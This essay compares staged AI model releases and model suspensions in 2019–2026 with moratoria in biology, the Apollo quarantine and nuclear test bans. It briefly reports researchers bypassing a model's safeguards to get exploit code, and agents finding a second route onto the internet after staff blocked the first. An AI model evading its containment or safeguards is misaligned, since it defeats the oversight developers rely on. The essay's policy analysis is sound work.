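*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described how OpenAI and four partner institutions used the time between releases. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said in August 2019 that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

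By November, the Cornell team had credibility scores for three model sizes: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the largest, though this comparison was with a model that was already public, whereas the August one had been with real journalism. Comparing each release only with the previous one can make every step look small, even when the steps add up to a large change.

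The other findings were less reassuring. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9%.

OpenAI released the full model largely because it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff watched public forums and saw people discuss misusing GPT-2, but these people showed little technical skill and did not seem to be building anything. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that well-resourced groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe. It is also impossible to tell from the record whether staging prevented misuse or GPT-2 just wasn't useful enough to criminals.

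By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could, while a student in Munich decided against publishing his after talking to other researchers. By November, other developers had released larger language models, so OpenAI was holding back very little by the last stage. It completed its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

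### Vetted users first

Developers now tend to keep model parameters private and divide access by user instead of by model size. They first give a small group of vetted users a version with few restrictions. The public then gets a version that refuses certain requests. Over time, the developer can admit more people to the less restricted version and make the public version refuse fewer harmless requests. In 2026 the main worry was hacking. Defenders and attackers need much the same skills because both start by looking for flaws in software.

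Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview when it released the model in April 2026. Under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 other organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic would offer such models to everyone only after making progress on safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

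On 2 June, Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built sufficiently robust safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but automated classifiers screen users' requests. Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

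Anthropic evidently judged that it had met its condition. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June. But it had not published a test for what counted as "sufficient", and outsiders could not tell what had changed in a week. The version with fewer safeguards never became public, and in November the latest such version, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still available only to vetted organisations.

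OpenAI started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its examples, the default model refused to write code demonstrating a published software flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but would not run it against a live system. The most permissive version, for specialists such as authorised penetration testers, would do both.

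OpenAI expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying users, limiting them to approved work and monitoring for misuse. It broadened access in August by adding two tiers to Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and introducing a more permissive version of GPT-5.6. It never specified how much these checks had to improve, so nobody can say whether it met its condition.

OpenAI's existing rules required safeguards that sufficiently minimised risk before GPT-6 Astra could be released. In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September after the halts in the model's training, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that its safeguards met this standard. OpenAI began the rollout two days later. In tests using prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the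 model did not refuse them all, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring.

OpenAI planned to open access for advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier. It did not say what the testers had to establish before the next group could join.

### How much time defenders gain

These stages are meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. By June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

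Anthropic estimated in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models further shorten the time that a staged release can restrict access to such capabilities, because nobody can vet the people who download them. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

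Suppose a developer restricts a model to vetted users for nine months, and an open-weight model matches it after four. For the first four months, defenders in the programme have an ability that most attackers lack. After that, attackers can download an equivalent, so the last five months of the restriction give defenders no head start. If the open-weight model took seven months to catch up, defenders would have a head start for all but the last two months.

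Now suppose that defenders work at a steady pace and need six months to repair the flaws they have found. When the open-weight model arrives after four months, a third of the flaws will remain. Keeping the original model restricted for longer won't help with those flaws. Admitting more defenders at the start might help, if they can share the repairs. This is a good argument for widening the vetted group quickly.

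Restricting access to a model may lengthen the lag, however, because some developers improve their models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones, a process called distillation. Fable 5's safeguards also divert some distillation requests. The lag on a particular skill can be much longer or shorter than the average.

Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations for nine weeks before Fable 5 came out, well under even a four-month lag for downloadable models. If the UK institute's estimate is right, by mid-November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch, attackers could probably have downloaded a model with similar hacking skills, although Anthropic's newer models were further ahead.

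### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Access can also narrow after a release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone.

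A report by Amazon researchers triggered the suspension. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the suspension kept very little from attackers. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it.

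The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why a complete suspension was necessary.

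Users got back a more restricted model. The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, and some people complained that Fable 5 had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that government interventions should follow a predictable process so that companies know what standards to meet. This suspension instead ended through more than two weeks of negotiation. The article also called this the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, but Italy had done so within its own borders three years earlier.

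### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

On 12 April, the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to this use and have false information about them corrected or deleted, and ask users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, before every change was complete, because the authority had given OpenAI until September to introduce a fuller age check.

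The conditions for restoring access were much clearer here than for Fable 5, partly because an official can more easily check whether a website has a privacy notice and an objection form than whether a model will resist the next attempt to misuse it.

In January 2025, the same authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Because the two sides disagreed about whether the authority had any power over the company, a list of required fixes was unlikely to settle the matter quickly. It is unclear whether the order is still in force. The order could not have removed DeepSeek's models from Italy, because the company had published their parameters and people could run them on their own computers.

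### Why nobody can recall published parameters

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day of the order because users reached it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If a developer instead publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can run the model offline, pass on copies or train it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can take down its own copy and stop releasing updates, but a government that wanted to withdraw the model would have to find every other copy.

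OpenAI therefore could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release. If it had discovered serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter version in September 2019, it could have held back the largest version but could not have withdrawn the one people were misusing.

A company that restricts a model because it is dangerous also has to guard the parameters, because theft can have the same effect as publication. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers and intended to publish the parameters later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the parameters leaked after 12 days.

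### Temporary tiers and lasting privileges

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm inside a programme can offer customers work that a rival outside it can't match. Defenders outside the programmes have to use the public models, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates with those models.

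OpenAI had anticipated this complaint. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it called it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. Some of those left out have also accepted the arrangement. Willison, who was not a trusted partner, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

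Access has become easier and cheaper. Since 6 October, security professionals with a paid Claude plan have been able to apply for one of three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The price per million input tokens has fallen from $25 for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

But the top tier has remained with every new model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, so the public always gets the newest abilities with the most sensitive ones blocked. That may be justified because each model is more capable than the last. Restricting an older model is much harder to justify once attackers can download an equally capable one, and neither company has promised to drop its restrictions at that point.

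*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board", rather than developers, should decide who gets early access to models. Outside auditors would then have less reason to worry about losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing, but for now the company decides which organisations get Mythos.

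## Research moratoria and quarantines in biology and spaceflight

Biologists have repeatedly paused and resumed risky experiments since 1974, and NASA quarantined three crews on their return from the Moon. Unlike the AI pauses of 2026, most of these measures ended long ago, and the rest have lasted long enough to run past their planned end dates.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people, although no accident had happened.

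In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Most other recombinant DNA work could continue. The halt was to last until people had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition was vague, but Berg and colleagues also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a deadline for a decision.

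The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that it was "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards. They published their conclusions as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

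The moratorium was easier to maintain because few laboratories could do the experiments. Most of the people able to break it could fit into one conference hall, and two of the letter's signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed a central technique. Commercial interest was also only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech, one of the first companies built on it, was founded only in 1976.

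The scientists at Asilomar also matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, rather than simply allowing or banning the work. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. NIH still prohibited a few kinds of experiment. Researchers could do the rest without proving that the work was safe, as long as they found a laboratory of the right level. OpenAI used a similar condition in August 2026, when it let work on Astra restart job by job under stricter controls.

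Evidence that the research was safe came after the moratorium, so it explains why NIH later relaxed its rules but not why the moratorium ended. In 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Berg and colleagues had wanted to postpone this type of experiment. A permanent ban would have prevented researchers from learning that such experiments were much less dangerous than they had feared.

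NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, but it never abolished them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a replacement almost 50 years after the first edition. The moratorium was short partly because NIH could keep the rules that followed it in place for decades while revising them.

Some people thought scientists should not make this decision alone. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month halt on the riskier work at Harvard and MIT. The halt ended up lasting about seven months, until a panel of residents had reviewed the question and the council had passed local safety rules.

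### Bird flu research, 2012 to 2013

In late 2011, two research groups, in the Netherlands and the United States, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and international organisations discuss it.

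The pause lasted just over a year, ending in January 2013 (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The researchers had chosen 60 days without knowing how long governments would take. The US government acted quickly on one part of the problem, ordering federal agencies in March 2012 to review all the studies they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1 (Akst, *Risky Research Review*). But the rules for funding this kind of flu research came only in February 2013, so researchers who depended on US money had to wait longer than colleagues in countries that had already settled their rules.

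Nobody could have forced the signatories to keep the pause for a year. They probably did so because the field was small, their funders were watching, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. The extension was also reasonable, because the discussion that the pause was meant to allow had hardly begun when the original 60 days ended.

### The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017

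The argument soon widened to gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to infect another species. The Scientist's *dual-use research* traces the next halt to a few safety lapses at federal laboratories. In the summer of 2014, government staff mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room.

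In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new projects that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It could only encourage researchers already doing such work to stop, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). The pause did not cover ordinary testing of naturally occurring viruses. Funding agencies could exempt a project they considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH eventually let about half of the roughly 20 affected projects continue. Some of these involved MERS, which was then causing outbreaks in the Middle East.

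The government set no end date for the pause but planned to lift it once it had commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, taken advice and adopted a policy for deciding which projects to fund. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, and the health department introduced a review in which a panel of officials and experts would weigh the dangers of a proposed project before it received money.

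The exemptions probably made the pause easier to sustain, because researchers with an urgent case did not need to oppose the whole pause. They also make its effect harder to judge. A pause that exempts half of the affected projects prevents much less work than the word "pause" suggests, though this one may still have stopped the most dangerous experiments.

### The order of May 2025

In 2024, the US government wrote broader rules for reviewing risky pathogen research. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) linked them to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work in Wuhan. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order giving his science office 120 days to revise or replace them. The order also directed agencies to end or suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function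 research" in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules.

NIH (2025) carried out the order in June. It said it would end support for such work by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend its other support for such work "at least until" the new policy took effect, as quoted by the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*.

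The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged research suspended until agencies have issued guidance and set up a single independent body to review projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance, the second of which fell in mid-November. About a week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the research as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The policy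 also sets a later deadline of 180 days for agencies' own guidance, so officials could argue that they have until January 2027.

This exit condition is unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether the guidance and the review body exist. But it has nothing to do with whether a suspended project is dangerous. Only the government can meet it, and the officials responsible lose very little while the researchers wait.

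The definition of dangerous research is also a problem. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that the government had paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment, one of the main things tuberculosis researchers need to understand. A letter from an NIH official listed another 172 awards on various subjects for possible suspension.

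The new policy will make the pause permanent for some projects. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Less clear cases will go to the review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities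 and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

The policy also binds only institutions that take federal money. Others are "strongly encouraged" to follow it, though ignoring it could affect their later grant applications. The drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law.

### The Apollo quarantine

NASA's problem was closer to isolating an AI model than to pausing research. In the 1960s, scientists feared that astronauts might bring back lunar microbes that could harm people, crops or animals. The chance seemed small, but nobody had examined a lunar sample, and the damage might have been enormous.

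Officials disagreed about how much to spend on such a remote danger. A National Academies chronology records that in 1965 NASA staff in Houston argued that material near the lunar surface was surely sterile, while a Public Health Service representative thought an effective quarantine would be worth $50 million. NASA built a laboratory in Houston for the crews and samples. NASA quarantined the astronauts from the first three landings, Apollo 11, 12 and 14, for 21 days, along with a doctor and an engineer who had met them on their return.

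The Apollo 11 quarantine looked orderly in public. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) uses archives to compare the quarantine with NASA's assurances that nothing could escape. Containment failed before the crew reached the laboratory. The capsule vented air as it descended, and its hatch was open to the ocean after splashdown (IFLScience, *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined*). NASA could have kept the astronauts sealed inside until a ship lifted the capsule aboard, but staying in a hot, rolling capsule at sea was dangerous. Equipment in the laboratory also failed and exposed staff to lunar material.

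NASA officials knew that the quarantine would probably not hold, according to the Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck*. In a passage quoted by CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*, Degroot concluded that any microbes aboard Apollo 11 would likely have escaped and that the protocol looked successful "only because it was not needed".

NASA handled the end of its lunar quarantine much better than the containment itself. It dropped the quarantine from Apollo 15 onwards because samples from Apollo 11 and 12 had shown no sign of life, according to Scientific American. It had still quarantined the Apollo 14 crew, who landed in different terrain. This is one of the few cases in which officials lifted a measure because they had tested the hazard itself. But the tests took weeks, and the capsule had been opened within minutes of landing in the Pacific, so NASA would have discovered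 anything dangerous in the first samples only after it had reached the ocean.

### Two cases without a firm end

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, without passing a law to do so. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. Other governments also wanted more caution, and mad cow disease had damaged public trust in food regulators.

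The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved imports of a genetically modified sweetcorn. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. It is hard to say how much the complaint hastened the end of the halt, since the EU had been writing the new rules anyway.

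The halt eased much more for imports than for farming. The EU later approved a modified potato, but a court annulled the approval. Since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing approved crops, and most have done so. The stated condition for ending the halt had been met, but many governments had objections that labelling could not resolve.

Smallpox is an unusual case because the measure meant to be temporary is storage of the virus. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, two laboratories, one each in the United States and the Soviet Union, kept the only declared stocks. A WHO committee recommended destroying them by the end of 1993. Governments postponed this to 1995, then 1999, then 2002, so that scientists could finish work on vaccines, drugs and tests. In 2002 they allowed further research without setting a new date for destruction.

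Supporters of keeping the smallpox stocks argue that an enemy may have secret samples and that researchers need the live virus to prepare for an attack. The vials found in 2014 showed that the official count of two locations was wrong, though only through carelessness. In 2017, Canadian researchers reported building a close relative of smallpox from manufactured DNA, which suggests that destroying the last stocks would no longer remove the threat completely. These arguments are serious, but some would apply in any future year, and "until the research is finished" is a weak condition because there is always another useful experiment.

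### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Planned length | Actual length | Exit condition | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers' own concern | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months | Hazards evaluated; some questions resolved | Graded containment rules |
| H5N1, 2012 | Virus that spread between ferrets | Work making H5N1 more transmissible among mammals | 60 days | About a year; longer for US-funded work | Time for debate; later, national rules | US funding reviews |
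| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | New US funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS work | No date | 38 months | New funding policy | Review of individual projects |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Presidential order | US funding under a broad definition | 120 days to write a policy | More than 18 months; in force in late November 2026 | Guidance and review body exist | Funding ban for some work, review for the rest |
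| Apollo, 1969 | Possible lunar microbes | Crews, samples and equipment | 21 days per crew | 21 days for each of three crews; dropped in 1971 | No illness in the crew; samples lifeless | No quarantine for later Apollo crews |
| EU modified crops, 1998 | Public distrust and governments' objections | New approvals | No date | More than five years | Labelling and tracing rules | New approval rules; later, national opt-outs |
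| Smallpox stocks, 1980 | Eradication | Virus held in two laboratories | Destruction by end of 1993 | No destruction date since 2002 | Research finished | Continued storage |

Measures lasted longer than planned when a government had to write rules before they could end. The 2012 pause was planned for 60 days and lasted a year. The 2025 order set a period of 120 days, but no policy appeared until day 441. The Apollo crews left quarantine on time because NASA had based the 21 days on how long an infection might take to show itself, and their release didn't depend on anyone agreeing on a policy.

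The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best model of a research pause that ended on purpose. Its supporters had arranged a meeting at Asilomar where the scientists doing the work could decide what to do next. They could also offer graded containment as an alternative to the moratorium. Without that option, the scientists might have had to choose between continuing the halt and dropping it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

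These halts relied on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. High-containment laboratories and people trained to work in them are rare. Training a frontier model also requires rare facilities, so the analogy holds in this respect for the largest training runs. It is much weaker for research on better algorithms, which may need only a few chips, and for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

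A bigger difference is funding. The pauses of 2014 and 2025 worked by withholding grants from scientists who had few other sources of support. AI companies pay for their own training and raise capital from investors, so a government would need to control chips or pass a law to pause their work. AI companies also have more to lose by waiting. Biologists competed for discoveries and prizes, but a year's delay risked losing a virologist a publication, while it could lose an AI company its customers, its staff and perhaps its place among the leading developers.

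Genetically modified crops are the closest commercial parallel to AI, because large companies wanted to sell them. The EU kept new products out of its market for years, but farmers in the Americas planted more modified crops every year during that time. A similar restriction on AI might hold within a large market but do little to slow development elsewhere.

AI agents can also look for ways around their containment. OpenAI's agents found another way onto the internet after staff had closed the first. A bacterium can multiply and evolve, but it doesn't look for a flaw in the laboratory's ventilation. Biologists could also weaken a bacterial strain so that it would die outside the laboratory, then use it in thousands of experiments, so evidence about that strain remained useful for years. Developers have no equally dependable way to make a model harmless outside its sandbox, and they replace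 their models every few months, so they may learn little about the next model from tests on the current one. AI does have the advantage that a developer can immediately stop a model on its own servers and examine detailed records of what it did.

These seven cases also can't establish how often a pause holds or ends on time. They are famous and were chosen partly because they left good records. A call for a moratorium that everybody ignored is much less likely to appear in a history of moratoria. The cases also aren't independent, since the three halts on pathogen research came from one long dispute with many of the same scientists and the same main funder.

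## Nuclear test moratoria and arms treaties

Nuclear test moratoria and arms treaties are a better guide than the pauses in biology research to how a pause between competing states might hold or end. Most of the biologists who paused their research depended on a few funders, while nuclear powers have no authority above them, and each has had to judge for itself whether its rivals had really stopped.

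### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. This put the United States under great political pressure to respond, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By early November, both countries and Britain had stopped testing. Each had declared its own halt, without signing a treaty, while negotiators in Geneva worked on a permanent ban. France took no part and exploded its first bomb in 1960.

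The talks stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismometer, so the Western powers wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it feared spying would reveal that it had exaggerated its arsenal, as Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) explains.

The Soviet government announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so the next day. In October it detonated two devices with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons, according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

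Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought the Soviet Union could not have tested at such a pace without at least a year of preparation. If so, it had begun preparing by the autumn of 1960, while its diplomats were still negotiating. This did not violate the moratorium, which covered only explosions, so scientists could go on designing weapons and engineers could build devices and prepare the test sites. The U.S. Department of State's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) suggested that the Soviet Union might have stockpiled weapons it had never tested and now wanted to check that they worked. Critics of an AI pause fear the same kind of overhang, in which untested ideas build up during the halt, as they did here for three years, and are ready for use as soon as it ends.

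The United States was less ready. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first, a small one, followed ten days later. American atmospheric tests resumed only on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*. The delay was partly political. Kennedy's government debated the step for a long time, and the Americans wanted to use Britain's site at Christmas Island, where Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance on the British side.

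The value of the head start is hard to judge. Time reported a widespread view in Washington that the moratorium and the new Soviet tests had badly cut the American lead, though the United States was still ahead. According to the intelligence estimate, newly tested designs were very unlikely to become usable weapons within the next few months.

Preparation let the Soviet government act within a day on its decision to resume testing, before anyone could renegotiate or get ready to respond, but it doesn't explain the decision itself. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reports that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, blamed Western threats of war over his proposed peace treaty with Germany. The American intelligence estimate concluded that technical and military needs had weighed increasingly in favour of resuming, and Khrushchev said his military leaders were pressing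 those needs.

The Geneva conference collapsed soon afterwards. In 1963 the three powers agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal.

### Why the second moratorium has lasted

Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American nuclear tests in October 1992. The law allowed a limited number of tests after that, but President Clinton extended the moratorium, and it was still in force more than 33 years after it began.

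A substitute for testing made this much easier. Since 1993 the United States has run a stockpile stewardship programme, which uses computer simulations, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing weapons to check that the arsenal still works. According to the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, the Department of Energy has told the White House that explosive tests are unnecessary and would be counterproductive. The officials who would otherwise have the most reason to ask for tests therefore have little need for them.

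The United States also had the most to lose from a general return to testing. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped, far more than China, so a worldwide halt preserved its advantage in data. Axios' *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says* (2025) noted that ending the moratorium could arguably help China.

Monitoring makes it harder to cheat. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and 187 countries have signed it. It is not yet legally binding, because it enters into force only after 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States, have not. The signatories built its monitoring network anyway, so countries can already check on each other. The network has hundreds of stations that measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material in the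 atmosphere.

Tests with a very low nuclear yield are extremely hard for the network to detect. US government reports have repeatedly raised concerns that Russia and China may have carried out such tests. Kimball (2025), the Arms Control Association's director, recommends technical talks on confidence-building measures at former test sites. A tiny test is much less useful to a weapons designer than a full one, so some undetected cheating may not give other countries enough reason to resume testing.

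President Trump put the moratorium in doubt in October 2025, when he said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, pointed out that Trump had assigned the testing to the Pentagon, which might mean he wanted to test missiles instead of warheads (*Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks*).

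In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* still found it unclear whether U.S. policy would change. In early 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the Deep Cuts Commission, an international group of arms control experts, concluded that explosive testing might resume. President Putin had ordered his military to develop options for testing, although his spokesman said Russia would test only if the United States did. China said it would keep to its moratorium.

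The 1992 law that began the testing halt no longer seems to prevent new tests. The Congressional Research Service calls the moratorium voluntary, and within days of Trump's statement members of Congress introduced bills to block new tests, which they would hardly have needed to do if the law still prevented them. The United States would still need at least 36 months to resume contained underground tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), so opponents would have far more time to object than in 1961. Other countries may be better prepared. The New York Times' *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing after decades revives a Cold War debate* reported some evidence of preparations at China's old test site.

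### What treaties specify about their own end

A government can end a moratorium that rests on policy with an announcement, whereas a treaty usually has a clause on how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed such clauses in nine arms and environmental agreements and some of their successors. None of the agreements names criteria for deciding that it has achieved its purpose and can stop. The clauses mainly regulate what happens if a country wants to leave before then.

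| Agreement | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | Two years | Japan's notice ended it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first; unlimited since 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States left in 2002 |
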